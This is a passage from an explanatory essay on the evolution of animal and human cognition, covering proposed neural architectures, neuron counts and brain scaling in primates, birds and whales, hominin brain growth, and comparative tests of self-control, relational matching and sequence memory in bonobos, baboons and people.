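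Vertebrates, and cephalopods such as the octopus, have several recurrent systems that run side by side and affect one another. Barron and colleagues call this architecture *laminated*, although its parts need not form physical layers. The mammalian cortex has layers and the corresponding part of a bird's brain has clusters, but Barron and colleagues think information probably flows through the two in equivalent ways. In mammals, loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia select a goal, and loops between the cortex and the cerebellum refine the movements needed to reach it. With practice, control of the movement shifts partly from the cortex to the cerebellum. A laminated brain can also predict the results of an action over several timescales at once. However, two tasks that need the same representation interfere with each other, which limits how much the animal can do at the same time.

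Barron and colleagues assign the last architecture, *reflection*, to humans. In computer science, a reflective program can read and change its own code. A reflective brain can represent its own control flow and alter it to suit the task, so a person can learn better methods as well as better answers. For example, someone who keeps making mistakes in long division might decide to write down every remainder before going on. Language helps because a sentence can serve as an instruction. Barron and colleagues do not list a separate drawback for reflection, but they note that the human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses 20% of its energy. They add that great flexibility is of little benefit to small, short-lived animals.

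### Lists based on what animals can do

Other lists start from abilities. The best known, which Barron and colleagues summarise, is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's division of creatures into four kinds. *Darwinian* creatures adapt only by natural selection. *Skinnerian* creatures also learn from reward and punishment. *Popperian* creatures can test an action in an internal model of the world before risking it, and *Gregorian* creatures also use language and learn from the minds of others.

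Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition*, propose five transitions in learning:

- learning in the first animals with neurons, mainly by getting used to stimuli or becoming more sensitive to them
- limited associative learning, which links simple stimuli and responses
- *unlimited associative learning*, in which an animal can give value to new combinations of sights, sounds and actions, and can learn across a gap in time
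- imagination, which allows an animal to plan by choosing among imagined events
- human thought with symbols, and learning from culture

In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) hold that unlimited associative learning amounts to sentience. They use it as a marker that a lineage has crossed from non-conscious to conscious life.

The lists differ on where to place insects. Ginsburg and Jablonka think unlimited associative learning evolved mostly in vertebrates and in arthropods, the group that includes insects, so they put some insects on the same step as fish. Barron, Halina and Klein separate insects from fish because their brains have different control flow. The lists also differ on planning. For Dennett and for Ginsburg and Jablonka, an internal model makes a new kind of mind. Barron and colleagues find a basic internal model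 in insects and a richer one in vertebrates, but don't treat it as a separate architecture. Ginsburg and Jablonka link even limited associative learning to a central nervous system, so evidence of such learning in sea anemones, which lack one, is awkward for their account.

Researchers also disagree about causes. Barron and colleagues argue that any list of transitions based on capacities faces a dilemma. If a new capacity helped the first animals that had it, ordinary natural selection explains it, and there is no need to call it a major transition. If it helped only their distant descendants, its origin is unexplained, because selection cannot favour something for its future benefits. Language is especially hard to explain because it is of little use to a first speaker whom nobody understands.

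They propose that selection favoured each new architecture because it did an existing job more efficiently. Loops, for example, might have spread because they used less energy than extra layers of neurons. New kinds of learning came later and do not explain why the loops evolved.

But someone who prefers a list of capacities can give the same kind of answer. A capacity may spread because of a small immediate benefit and later make much more possible. The dilemma defeats only an account that explains a capacity's origin by its later benefits, and Saberi is not convinced that Ginsburg and Jablonka do this. Early forms of a new kind of learning could have helped animals at once, and selection could then have favoured brains that supported it. Saberi therefore treats the two accounts as complementary, since the most efficient wiring depends on what an animal needs to learn. Current evidence can't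 settle the matter. Brains do not fossilise, and Barron, Halina and Klein claim only to explain how the transitions could have happened.

*Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities* (Lotem and Halpern, 2025) argues for a more gradual account, in which advanced abilities can evolve through fine adjustments to basic learning, without new architectures. It focuses on chunking, the process by which a brain combines several elements into one unit and associates that unit with others. If this account is right, two species with similar wiring could differ greatly in what they learn.

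### Coordination before neurons

The ancestors of animals probably coordinated their bodies before they had neurons. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, calls this "transition zero". Choanoflagellates, the closest living relatives of animals, sometimes form colonies whose cells change shape together, altering the flow of the water they feed from. A sponge has no neurons or muscle cells, but it can contract its whole body in a slow "sneeze". The signals pass from each cell to its neighbours, which is slow in a large body.

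In the next stage, some cells specialise in coordination. Nejad Kourki includes both neurons and the cells that release hormones. After that, specialised cells join into larger units such as nerve cords, brains and glands. This sequence describes in more detail the nerve nets and central nervous systems at the start of the other scheme, and makes both look less abrupt. Sponges already have components of synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, so neurons did not have to evolve from nothing. Jellyfish and their relatives have little overall integration, but many have a ring of nerves around the mouth, and some have small sense organs that contain eyes.

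The two accounts classify flatworms differently. Barron and colleagues use a flatworm as their example of a centralised nervous system, while Nejad Kourki lists flatworms among the animals whose nervous systems lack considerable integration. Convention partly determines how many neurons must be gathered in one place to count as a centre.

Nejad Kourki finds only a loose match between the later architectures and changes in physical structure. On this view, complex brains came from further rounds of the same processes, in which parts multiplied, took on different roles and joined into larger units. This leaves open whether recurrence, lamination and reflection are separate steps.

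### A test with artificial networks

Wiring is hard to study in living animals because any two species also differ in many other ways. In *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition* (2025), Voudouris, Barron, Halina, Klein and colleagues therefore varied the wiring of artificial neural networks. They made up rules for strings of 12 letters. A simple rule limited which letters could follow one another, while a more complex one might require the second half of the string to mirror the first. Each network trained on 800 strings and then classified 200 new ones by whether they obeyed the rule.

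Voudouris and colleagues compared one-way networks with plain and gated recurrent networks over a range of sizes. Plain recurrent networks mostly did worse than one-way ones, probably because they are unstable to train. Gated recurrent networks, which control what information the loop keeps and discards, did better than both. After allowing for size, they scored about 97.8% on the simplest kind of rule, against 96.5% for one-way networks. On the most complex kind, they scored 96.5%, against 92.8%. They suggest that the difficulty of training recurrent networks could act as a barrier between architectures, since a lineage might do worse before it did better.

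These gains are not a change of reach, because the one-way networks also learned most of the hardest task. But the test was unlikely to reveal one. Every string had 12 letters, so a network could often succeed by comparing letters a fixed distance apart, without the growing memory that longer strings would require. The more important difference is that a one-way network receives the whole string at once and cannot accept one longer than it was built for, whereas a recurrent network can keep taking in letters.

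Lamination gave no advantage overall and was a slight handicap on the more complex rules. This is weaker evidence against the scheme than it sounds, because the laminated networks combined the results of separate groups of neurons only at the end, while the parallel systems in a vertebrate's brain influence each other throughout.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

If new architectures matter for intelligence, animals that have them should be able to learn things that other animals cannot. Macphail's *null hypothesis* about non-human vertebrates challenges this. He proposed that there are no *qualitative* differences between species, in which one has a mechanism that another lacks, and no *quantitative* differences, in which both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently.

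His main reason was that when one of these species showed a kind of learning, researchers had also found it in all the others where they had looked for it systematically. He attributed differences in performance to *contextual variables*, such as how well an animal could see the stimuli, how hungry it was and how easily it could make the required response.

Colombo and Scarf reviewed the evidence again in 2020 and agreed that there are no qualitative differences. One of their examples is a task in which monkeys and pigeons learned to respond to five items in a fixed order, A to E. When experimenters later showed them two items at a time, the monkeys did well on every pair. The pigeons did well only if the pair included A or E, and were at chance on pairs from the middle of the list. The monkeys seemed to have a mental list, while the pigeons seemed to have a few rules, such as "respond to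 A first".

Colombo and Scarf suspected that the sudden change from a full list to a mixture of pairs had disrupted the pigeons' performance. They trained four pigeons on a four-item list, then included just four trials with B and C among 36 ordinary trials in each session. All four birds did well on the pair, so they evidently knew the order of the middle items. But this does not explain why monkeys, unlike pigeons, took longer to respond when the first item of a pair came later in the list, as if they were running through the list from the start. The two species may still have been using different mechanisms.

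Colombo and Scarf, unlike Macphail, think there are quantitative differences between species. Monkeys and chimpanzees learn many tasks more easily than pigeons do, depend less on careful arrangement of the test, and apply what they have learned to a wider range of new situations.

Other researchers are less ready to accept even the qualitative part. *Arthropod Intelligence?* points out that monkeys learn to sort pictures faster when they can attend to a single feature that determines the answer and ignore the rest, but pigeons do not. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, finds the null hypothesis more plausible than it first appears, but thinks it may be impossible to disprove because nobody can rule out every contextual variable. Failure to disprove it is therefore poor evidence that no limits exist.

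The hypothesis is also compatible with the five architectures, since all the vertebrates it covers have the laminated one. Comparing vertebrates with insects would be a better test, and insects do surprisingly well. Colombo and Scarf describe honeybees that learned to choose the matching stimulus in a Y-shaped maze and then applied the rule to a different sense, which nobody has shown in monkeys. Barron and colleagues expect a recurrent brain to learn some simple abstract relations, so the bees do not refute their scheme. But they do not name a specific task that vertebrates can learn and insects demonstrably cannot, so it remains unclear whether lamination extends what a brain can learn.

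### Whether reflection is a change in the brain

The five architectures, like Macphail's account, include a break between humans and other animals. There is much less neural evidence for this break than for recurrence. Barron and colleagues could identify recurrence in insects from maps of how information moves through a fruit fly's brain, but they have no such map for reflection. In their diagram, the human brain keeps the control flow of other laminated brains and adds "virtual" representations computed by the cerebral hemispheres.

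One proposal is that Broca's area, a region important for language, is especially good at processing long sequences, which might explain why toolmaking and language use overlapping parts of the brain. Neither point describes a new kind of wiring, and neither settles whether reflection needed language in order to evolve or language needed reflection.

As they describe it, reflection is closer to a capacity than to a structure, so their own objection to lists of capacities applies to it. The boundary between reflection and the level below is also unclear, because they accept that learning can already change the control flow in a laminated brain. A monkey and a person might therefore differ mainly in how much they can change it. But a computer can gain a new ability from a new program without any change to its circuits. If people use much the same circuits as monkeys do, but in a new way, that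 would be a real change of mechanism, even though a map of the wiring might not reveal it.

Another possibility is that the human transition took place between people rather than inside each brain. Dor (2023), in *Communication for collaborative computation*, notes that social learning, cooperation, mind reading and culture all occur in other animals, so none can mark where humans became different. Dor instead proposes *collaborative computation*, in which people use language to work on a problem together.

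### Gradual origins

An architecture can be a real level of organisation even if it arose gradually. The nematode worm *C. elegans* already has some feedback connections, although information in its nervous system flows mostly one way. A lineage could add more, a few at a time, until loops carried most of the signals, and no generation would differ much from its parents. Yet a circuit with loops can connect a stimulus with an event ten seconds later, while a purely one-way circuit whose activity dies away with the stimulus cannot, however long it trains. As with the matching brackets, the failure follows from how the system works. This argument is less decisive for real animals, because even simple worms have some loops and neurons can keep slow chemical traces of past events.

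Changes in a nervous system's wiring are harder to reverse than to make. Once a lineage depends on abilities that the older wiring cannot easily support, it is unlikely to return to that wiring.

Barron and colleagues nevertheless deny that later architectures are better. They call the transitions "cumulative but not progressive", meaning that each builds on earlier ones, but whether it helps depends on how the animal lives. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and a honeybee can find its way around after a few short learning flights. The scheme is a branching tree without humans at the top, and it doesn't rule out a further architecture.

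## Brain size and neuron number in primates and human ancestors

A human brain weighs about three times as much as a chimpanzee's. In the scheme of five architectures, it has the same basic control flow as other vertebrate brains, so the simplest explanation for what people can do is that they have more neurons. If that is right, the human brain should follow the same scaling pattern as other primate brains. It would depart from that pattern if it had far more neurons than expected for a primate brain of its size, or if one region had grown out of proportion.

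### Counting neurons

For a long time researchers estimated neuron numbers by *stereology*. They cut a brain into thin slices, counted the cells in small sample areas and scaled up. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced another method, the *isotropic fractionator*. A researcher grinds up a piece of brain in detergent, which breaks the cells open and destroys their connections but leaves their nuclei whole. A dye makes the nuclei glow, and shaking the liquid spreads them evenly. Since each cell has one nucleus, counting the nuclei in a few tiny samples and scaling up gives the number of cells in the piece. An antibody that attaches to the nuclei of neurons then shows what share of the cells are neurons.

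Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, compile figures for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. The gorilla figure is an estimate.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
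| Gorilla | 574 g | 8–9 billion |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion |

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that the cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but holds only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

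### The primate scaling rule

Among primates, the brain's mass in grams, M, rises with its number of neurons, N, roughly as

M = e^(−21.061) × N^1.130.

Doubling the number of neurons makes a primate brain about 2.2 times as heavy. In other mammals, brain mass scales with the number of neurons raised to the power 1.291, so doubling the number makes the brain about 2.4 times as heavy, because their neurons get larger as they become more numerous. The difference compounds with each doubling. For a brain of 1,500 g, the primate rule gives about 80 billion neurons and the rule for other mammals gives about 29 billion. Under the rule for other mammals, a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 6 kg.

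The human count is therefore close to what the primate rule predicts, but the match is less impressive than it looks, because the data behind the rule appear to include the human brain, which would pull the fitted line towards the human count. The fit is also looser for the cortex alone. A related formula that Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues use predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a primate with a brain of human mass, against 16.3 billion counted. This shortfall counts against the idea that humans have more neurons than expected.

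People who claim that the human brain is exceptional usually compare its size with that of the body. The *encephalization quotient* is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. The human quotient is 7 to 8 relative to mammals in general and over 3 relative to monkeys and apes. Herculano-Houzel objects that capuchin monkeys have higher quotients than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. The expected mass also depends on which species are used to calculate it. In one sample of primates that excluded great apes, the human brain was within 10% of the expected mass, and she suggests that gorillas and orangutans are the exceptions because their bodies are so large.

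Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, predicted human brain size without using any data from the human lineage, and still found the human brain exceptionally large for the body. This is compatible with the neuron counts, because a brain can be large for its body and have the number of neurons expected in a primate brain of its size.

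### The prefrontal cortex

The dispute over proportions is mainly about the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for planning and self-control. It covers 29% of the cortical surface in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus monkeys, according to figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann cited in *The prefrontal cortex*.

These figures do not settle the matter, because the prefrontal cortex generally takes up a larger share of larger brains. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that the question is whether the human prefrontal cortex is larger than this trend predicts. Suppose that its size grows as the size of the whole cortex to the power 1.2. If a cortex becomes three times as large, its prefrontal part becomes 3^1.2, or about 3.7, times as large. Starting from the chimpanzee's 17%, the share rises to about 21%. Brodmann's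 29% would be far above that. But a more recent analysis found that the prefrontal share of grey matter, which contains most of the neurons, is only about 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. That would make the human share about 20%, which is no more than this trend predicts.

Researchers disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex expanded disproportionately in humans. Smaers and colleagues found that the prefrontal surface grows in step with other areas in smaller primates, faster in great apes and much faster still in humans. Gabi and colleagues counted neurons instead. They found that the human prefrontal cortex has about 8% of cortical neurons and had not expanded relative to the rest of the cortex during human evolution. Neuroscience News reported their result in *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016).

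Part of the disagreement is about where the prefrontal cortex ends. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites a count that puts 34% of cortical neurons in the frontal lobe and 85% of those, or 29% of the total, in the prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal figure includes neighbouring areas that prepare movements. *A Brain for Speech* takes the middle position that the prefrontal cortex grew along with association areas further back, while areas for basic sensation and movement changed less.

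The human brain may be more unusual in its wiring. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* gives a figure of 1.7 for white matter, the long-distance connections, in the comparison that gave 1.2 for grey matter. A difference in connections could matter more than the same difference in cell numbers, as it does in a random network. However, Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014) report in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* that the cortex as a whole has the amount of white matter expected for its number of neurons.

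### How hominin brains grew

Fossil skulls show how brain size increased in *hominins*, the group that includes humans and all the extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) puts the earliest hominin brains at around 350 ml and those of late Stone Age *Homo sapiens*, some seven million years later, at an average of 1,499 ml. Assuming 25 years per generation, the average gain was about 0.004 ml per generation.

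An average like this could hide sudden steps. According to the theory of *punctuated equilibrium*, a species stays much the same for most of its existence, and change happens in short bursts, often when one species splits from another. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested this with brain volumes from 285 fossil individuals. They split each fossil's age into the average age of its species and the fossil's difference from that average. They could then test separately whether later species had larger brains relative to body size, and whether later members of the same species did.

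Only the change within species was statistically reliable. The number of times a lineage had split before a species arose did not predict that species' brain size. Brains grew while each species existed, and the next species kept the gain. They grew faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues conclude that ordinary change within populations can account for the whole increase in relative brain size.

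Body mass was unknown for 184 of the 285 individuals, so they drew a value at random from the range for the species, in some cases taking period and region into account. The results were much the same across 1,000 versions of the data, each with a different possible family tree, and under many other assumptions. But random body masses make it harder to detect a link between brain size and body mass within a species, so their failure to find one is weaker evidence than the trend over time.

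Other researchers describe a more stepwise pattern. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, finds little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million years ago, little change until 0.7 million years ago, and then growth again. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also emphasizes long periods without change and questions whether the trend was smooth. But even the shorter of Gingerich's two periods of growth lasted half a million years, or about 20,000 generations. He calculates that the typical change per generation was almost the same as biologists measure in living species. Neither account allows for a generation with brains much larger than its parents'.

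Brain volume also does not predict everything hominins did. *Homo floresiensis*, which stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 ml. The primate rule predicts about 27 billion neurons for a brain of that size, roughly the same as for a chimpanzee's. Yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits the species with sophisticated tools. Either such tools require less intelligence than archaeologists tend to assume, or a small hominin brain could do things that an ape brain of the same size cannot.

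### Self-control in 36 species

The largest attempt to link brain size to behaviour is a 2014 study by Evan MacLean and colleagues, which tested 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes the study's two tasks. In the *A-not-B task*, an animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it to another. Looking in the old place counted as an error. In the *cylinder task*, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall.

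Absolute brain volume predicted a species' success better than any other measure. The size of its social groups was not a strong predictor.

The relationship comes mostly from monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* (2025) reports that the correlation was significant among them (p < 0.01) but not among other mammals (p = 0.71). They were also the only group to do better than chance on the A-not-B task, which the paper presents as evidence that they alone can hold back a strong habitual response. That would be a difference in kind between their minds and those of other animals, but the comparison included only three species of bird and six of lemurs and their relatives, too few to show that these groups lack the ability.

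Later tests with the cylinder cast doubt on the break. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, found that these birds, with far smaller brains, did as well as great apes. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird also did well. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* points out that parrots do badly on the cylinder task, although they are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward. Stopping a movement and giving up food now for better food later may be quite different abilities, and a score on either is a narrow basis for ranking minds.

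Breeding experiments can test the effect of brain size more directly. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, studied guppies from lines bred for large or small brains. Relative to body size, the brains differed by more than 15%, and the larger brains had correspondingly more neurons. Earlier tests had found that the large-brained guppies also performed better on cognitive tasks. So within one species, more neurons can accompany better performance without any identified change in brain architecture.

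### Whether animals have a general intelligence

A single measure of the brain would be most useful if ability were also a single thing. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and one statistical factor, called *g*, or general intelligence, accounts for about 40% of the differences in their scores. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that studies of other animals have found factors accounting for 30% to 60%.

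Such percentages are easy to misread. If n tests all have the same correlation r with one another, a single factor accounts for (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variation, which for five tests is 20% even when r is zero. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) combined 555 correlations between tests and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). If five tests all correlated at that value, a single factor would account for 35% of the variation, although an animal's result on one test would account for only about 3% of the variation in another. Poirier and colleagues call the average correlation relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

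A general factor may be stronger in some species than in others. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons*, argue for one in pigeons. *A Modular Mind?* reports a chimpanzee study in which a single factor was not enough to explain the results. Scores on different tests can also correlate for reasons other than general intelligence, such as some animals being bolder or hungrier than others.

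Even a strong *g* within each species would not put different species on one scale. Within each species, the same individuals might do well on every task, while macaques as a species might be better at some tasks and baboons at others. *A Modular Mind?* describes a comparison of long-tailed macaques and olive baboons in which the differences between the species depended on the kind of task. However, one meta-analysis found a general factor across several groups of primates, and another found that absolute brain size was the best predictor of a primate species' cognitive ability.

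### Birds, elephants and whales

A macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and a macaque's is the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain (Vanderbilt University, *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’*, 2016). *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) examined 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. *Bird brains* suggests that flight favoured light brains with small, closely packed neurons.

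Neuron counts therefore explain much, but not all, of what brain size cannot. Ravens have far fewer forebrain neurons than chimpanzees, yet they do about as well as great apes on a range of physical and social tasks, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Crows have also succeeded with nested sequences. Ströckens et al. (2022) propose that the important number is how many neurons a bird has in associative areas, which combine information from different sources. Pigeons are harder to explain because they have about a seventeenth as many forebrain neurons as ravens, yet they did as well as monkeys at applying the idea of matching once experimenters improved the training.

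The total number of neurons cannot be the measure of intelligence, because an elephant has some 250 billion in its cerebellum alone, about three times as many as in the whole human brain. Its cerebellum has about 45 neurons for each one in its cortex. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues think that the extra cerebellar neurons help to control the trunk, and that only cortical neurons should count towards intelligence. This may be right, but researchers have now changed the measure from brain mass to neurons and then to cortical neurons, each time after the previous measure failed to put humans first. Since they chose cortical neurons partly for that reason, the fact that humans rank first is not strong evidence that the number of cortical neurons explains human intelligence.

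Some whales may have more cortical neurons than humans. Stereological studies have estimated more than 37 billion in a pilot whale, over twice the human number, and 12.8 billion in a minke whale. But when Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues applied the isotropic fractionator to a minke whale, they found 3.2 billion, close to the 3.4 billion predicted by the rule for non-primates. They argue that the earlier minke study sampled too little, because it used only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. The two methods roughly agree on the whale's other brain cells, which are much more numerous and so easier to sample.

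This is a strong criticism of the older figure, though the new one comes from doubling the count for half of a single animal's brain. One of the new study's senior scientists is Herculano-Houzel, whose theory a high count would have contradicted. She also edits the journal, which says it kept her out of the review. The pilot whale figure still needs a direct check, because Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues only predict about 3 billion neurons for that species from its brain mass.

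Even an accurate neuron count leaves out differences between neurons. A minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter and less branched fibres for receiving signals than a giraffe's, and may use much of their energy to produce heat. Neuron counts may therefore work fairly well for comparing intelligence within a group of similar animals, such as monkeys and apes, but not between groups.

### From a smooth cause to a curve of ability

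Hominin brains grew gradually, so a single mutation or the appearance of a new species probably did not produce a brain of modern size. Ability may still have increased abruptly, because a steady change can have an abrupt effect, as it does in the random network. If some kinds of learning need a minimum amount of memory or density of connections, a lineage could pass that threshold without any unusual change in its brain. The information-capacity theory of human uniqueness depends on this kind of possibility.

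Nor would a sudden increase in neurons have to bring a new ability. The extra ones might all serve a trunk.

Data from living primates fit both a sharp threshold and a steep but continuous rise in intelligence in the human lineage, because no living primate has a number of cortical neurons between the gorilla's 8 or 9 billion and the human 16 billion. The species that once filled the gap are extinct. Their stone tools are evidence of some of what they made, but not of what they could have learned from a good teacher.

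## Humans and other animals on sequences, relations and recursion

No living primate has more cortical neurons than a gorilla but fewer than a person, so researchers also look for the human difference in behaviour. They give people, apes, monkeys and birds the same task and ask whether the animals are slower, solve it in another way or cannot learn it at all. Some conclude that other animals lack one ability, such as comparing relations or remembering the order of events. Others think animals have much the same abilities as people but learn more slowly and remember less.

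### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that Darwin was wrong to call the difference between human and animal minds one of degree. They accept that animals learn a lot about relations they can perceive, but think that only humans compare the relations themselves. For example, a preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

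The usual test of this ability is relational matching. An animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose between BB and CD. The right choice is BB, because its two objects are also identical. After a pair of different objects, EF, the animal has to choose GH over JJ. Nothing in the sample appears among the choices, so matching by appearance does not help. Chimpanzees with some experience of using tokens as symbols have passed this test, and so have three orangutans and a gorilla without that experience. Baboons and pigeons have passed versions with many icons in each display.

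Penn and colleagues think an animal can pass without any idea of sameness, just by judging how varied the sample looks and picking the display that looks about as varied. *Entropy* measures this variety. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of log₂ 16, or 4 bits, two different icons have 1 bit, and identical icons have 0 bits however many there are. An animal that relies on variety should therefore do well with 16 icons and badly with two, but only on trials where the icons differ.

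Joël Fagot and colleagues found this pattern in two baboons. When they cut the sample from 16 icons to two, the baboons fell to chance on trials with different icons but did as well as before on trials with identical ones. The same cut made little difference to two people's performance. Since both species had passed the original test, this is good evidence that they solved it differently. It is weaker evidence that they differ in what they can learn, because the baboons might have learned to compare pairs with other training. In another experiment, baboons learned to treat two objects as the same if they had a similar history, such as both being things the baboon had eaten, which variety of appearance cannot explain.

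Penn and colleagues explain the human ability by comparing minds to a *physical symbol system*, the computer scientist Allen Newell's term for a system that builds structures out of symbols and works on them by rules. Such a system can represent "the dog chases the cat" with one slot for the chaser and another for the chased, and either animal can fill either slot. They say that humans and other animals differ in how closely their minds approximate such a system. Their account of a difference in kind therefore starts from a difference of degree in the underlying mechanisms, though they think the human mechanisms include processes that no other animal has.

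### Mental programs

In 2022 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed that humans store patterns differently from other animals. On their hypothesis, a person turns a pattern into a short mental program made of a few basic operations that can be repeated and placed inside one another. Another animal may learn only the list of items in the same pattern, or which item tends to follow which.

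*The language of geometry* describes a task that suits this idea, in which a person watches a sequence of positions on the corners of an octagon and predicts the next one. If the corners are numbered in order, the sequence might run 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 4, 6, 8. A short instruction can replace this list of eight positions: start at corner 1 and go round in steps of two, then repeat from corner 2. Adults and preschool children noticed symmetries and rotations like these and combined them into larger patterns. So did adults from the Munduruku, an Amazonian people with few words for geometry and little access to schooling.

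Dehaene's group compared people with baboons on a related task, which was to pick out the odd shape among six quadrilaterals. People in France and in rural Namibia found this much easier when the other five shapes were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular. The baboons learned the task but gained no such advantage from regular shapes.

This suggests that the baboons did not describe the shapes to themselves in terms of right angles and equal sides, but it does not establish that they never could. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, object that nobody knows which mental procedures other species can acquire, or whether animals lack the operations themselves or only lack enough memory to run them.

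### Memory for order

Memory for order is a simpler candidate for what sets humans apart. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collects 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In one, pigeons got food for pecking after stimulus A followed by stimulus B, but not after AA, BB or BA. They needed 1,000 trials with each sequence to reach 85% correct. People tested on the same task by Ghirlanda and colleagues passed 95% within 25 trials per sequence.

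The animals could tell the stimuli apart but had difficulty with sequences of them. Rats can learn to distinguish two single stimuli in 10 to 50 trials, but may need thousands to distinguish two sequences. In one experiment, pigeons learned to tell BAB from AAA with 95% accuracy in about 300 trials, yet hardly improved at telling BAB from AAB over about 2,000. BAB and AAB both end in AB, and across the experiments, accuracy was about 18 percentage points lower when the two sequences shared their last two stimuli.

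Ghirlanda and colleagues explain these mistakes with a model in which each stimulus leaves a trace of strength m. While the stimulus is present, m rises toward 1 at the rate r₁(1 − m). Afterwards, it falls toward 0 at the rate r₂m. In the model, the animal remembers only how strong each trace is when the sequence ends. The more similar these final strengths are for two sequences, the harder the sequences are to tell apart.

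Suppose, for example, that a trace covers half of its remaining distance to 1 while its stimulus is on, and falls to a quarter of its strength while the other stimulus is on. The four sequences then leave these traces:

| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| BA | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.53 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 |

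An animal with this memory should confuse AB most often with BB and least often with AA, and real animals do. The model's average error was 5.9% across 68 data sets. Ghirlanda and colleagues adjusted four parameters to fit the data, which makes the low error less impressive, but the model also explains why some sequences are much harder than others.

The claim covers only arbitrary sequences. Songbirds learn long songs and bats interpret series of echoes, probably with abilities that evolved for those purposes.

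### Four bonobos and five students

The 2017 collection included no great apes, which left open whether our closest relatives share the limit. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, gave the task to four bonobos. A touchscreen showed one of two colours, A or B, for a second and, after a short gap, showed the same colour or the other. The bonobo had to press the left button after AB and the right button after AA, BA or BB.

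After an average of 2,370 trials, the bonobos still performed close to chance. In the last 120 trials, they got 46% of the AB sequences right and 50% to 52% of each other type. Five students did nearly the same task with a computer mouse and averaged 79% correct after about 22 trials.

Kanzi, a bonobo famous for learning to communicate with a keyboard of symbols, did best. Over the whole test he was right on 61% to 63% of trials with each of the four sequences. These scores include repeated trials, because after a mistake the computer repeated the same sequence until the bonobo pressed the correct button. An animal could score about 62% without remembering any sequence if it guessed at random, then switched buttons four times out of five after a mistake.

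A more serious weakness of the comparison is that a student could pass without remembering the order at all. Half of the trials were AB, and AA, BA and BB made up a sixth each. A student who attended only to the last colour, pressing left for B and right for A, would be wrong only on BB and score 83%. The test ended once a student got 80% of the last 20 trials right.

For the same reason, poor memory for order cannot fully explain why the bonobos failed. Kanzi and another bonobo, Teco, had already learned to match a colour that had just disappeared, with 85% and 88% accuracy. Their accuracy fell to about 72% after a two-second delay and to chance after ten seconds. But the buttons appeared as soon as the last colour vanished, and remembering that colour would have been enough to do much better than they did. They probably never worked out what determined the right answer.

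### Whether the task has to make sense

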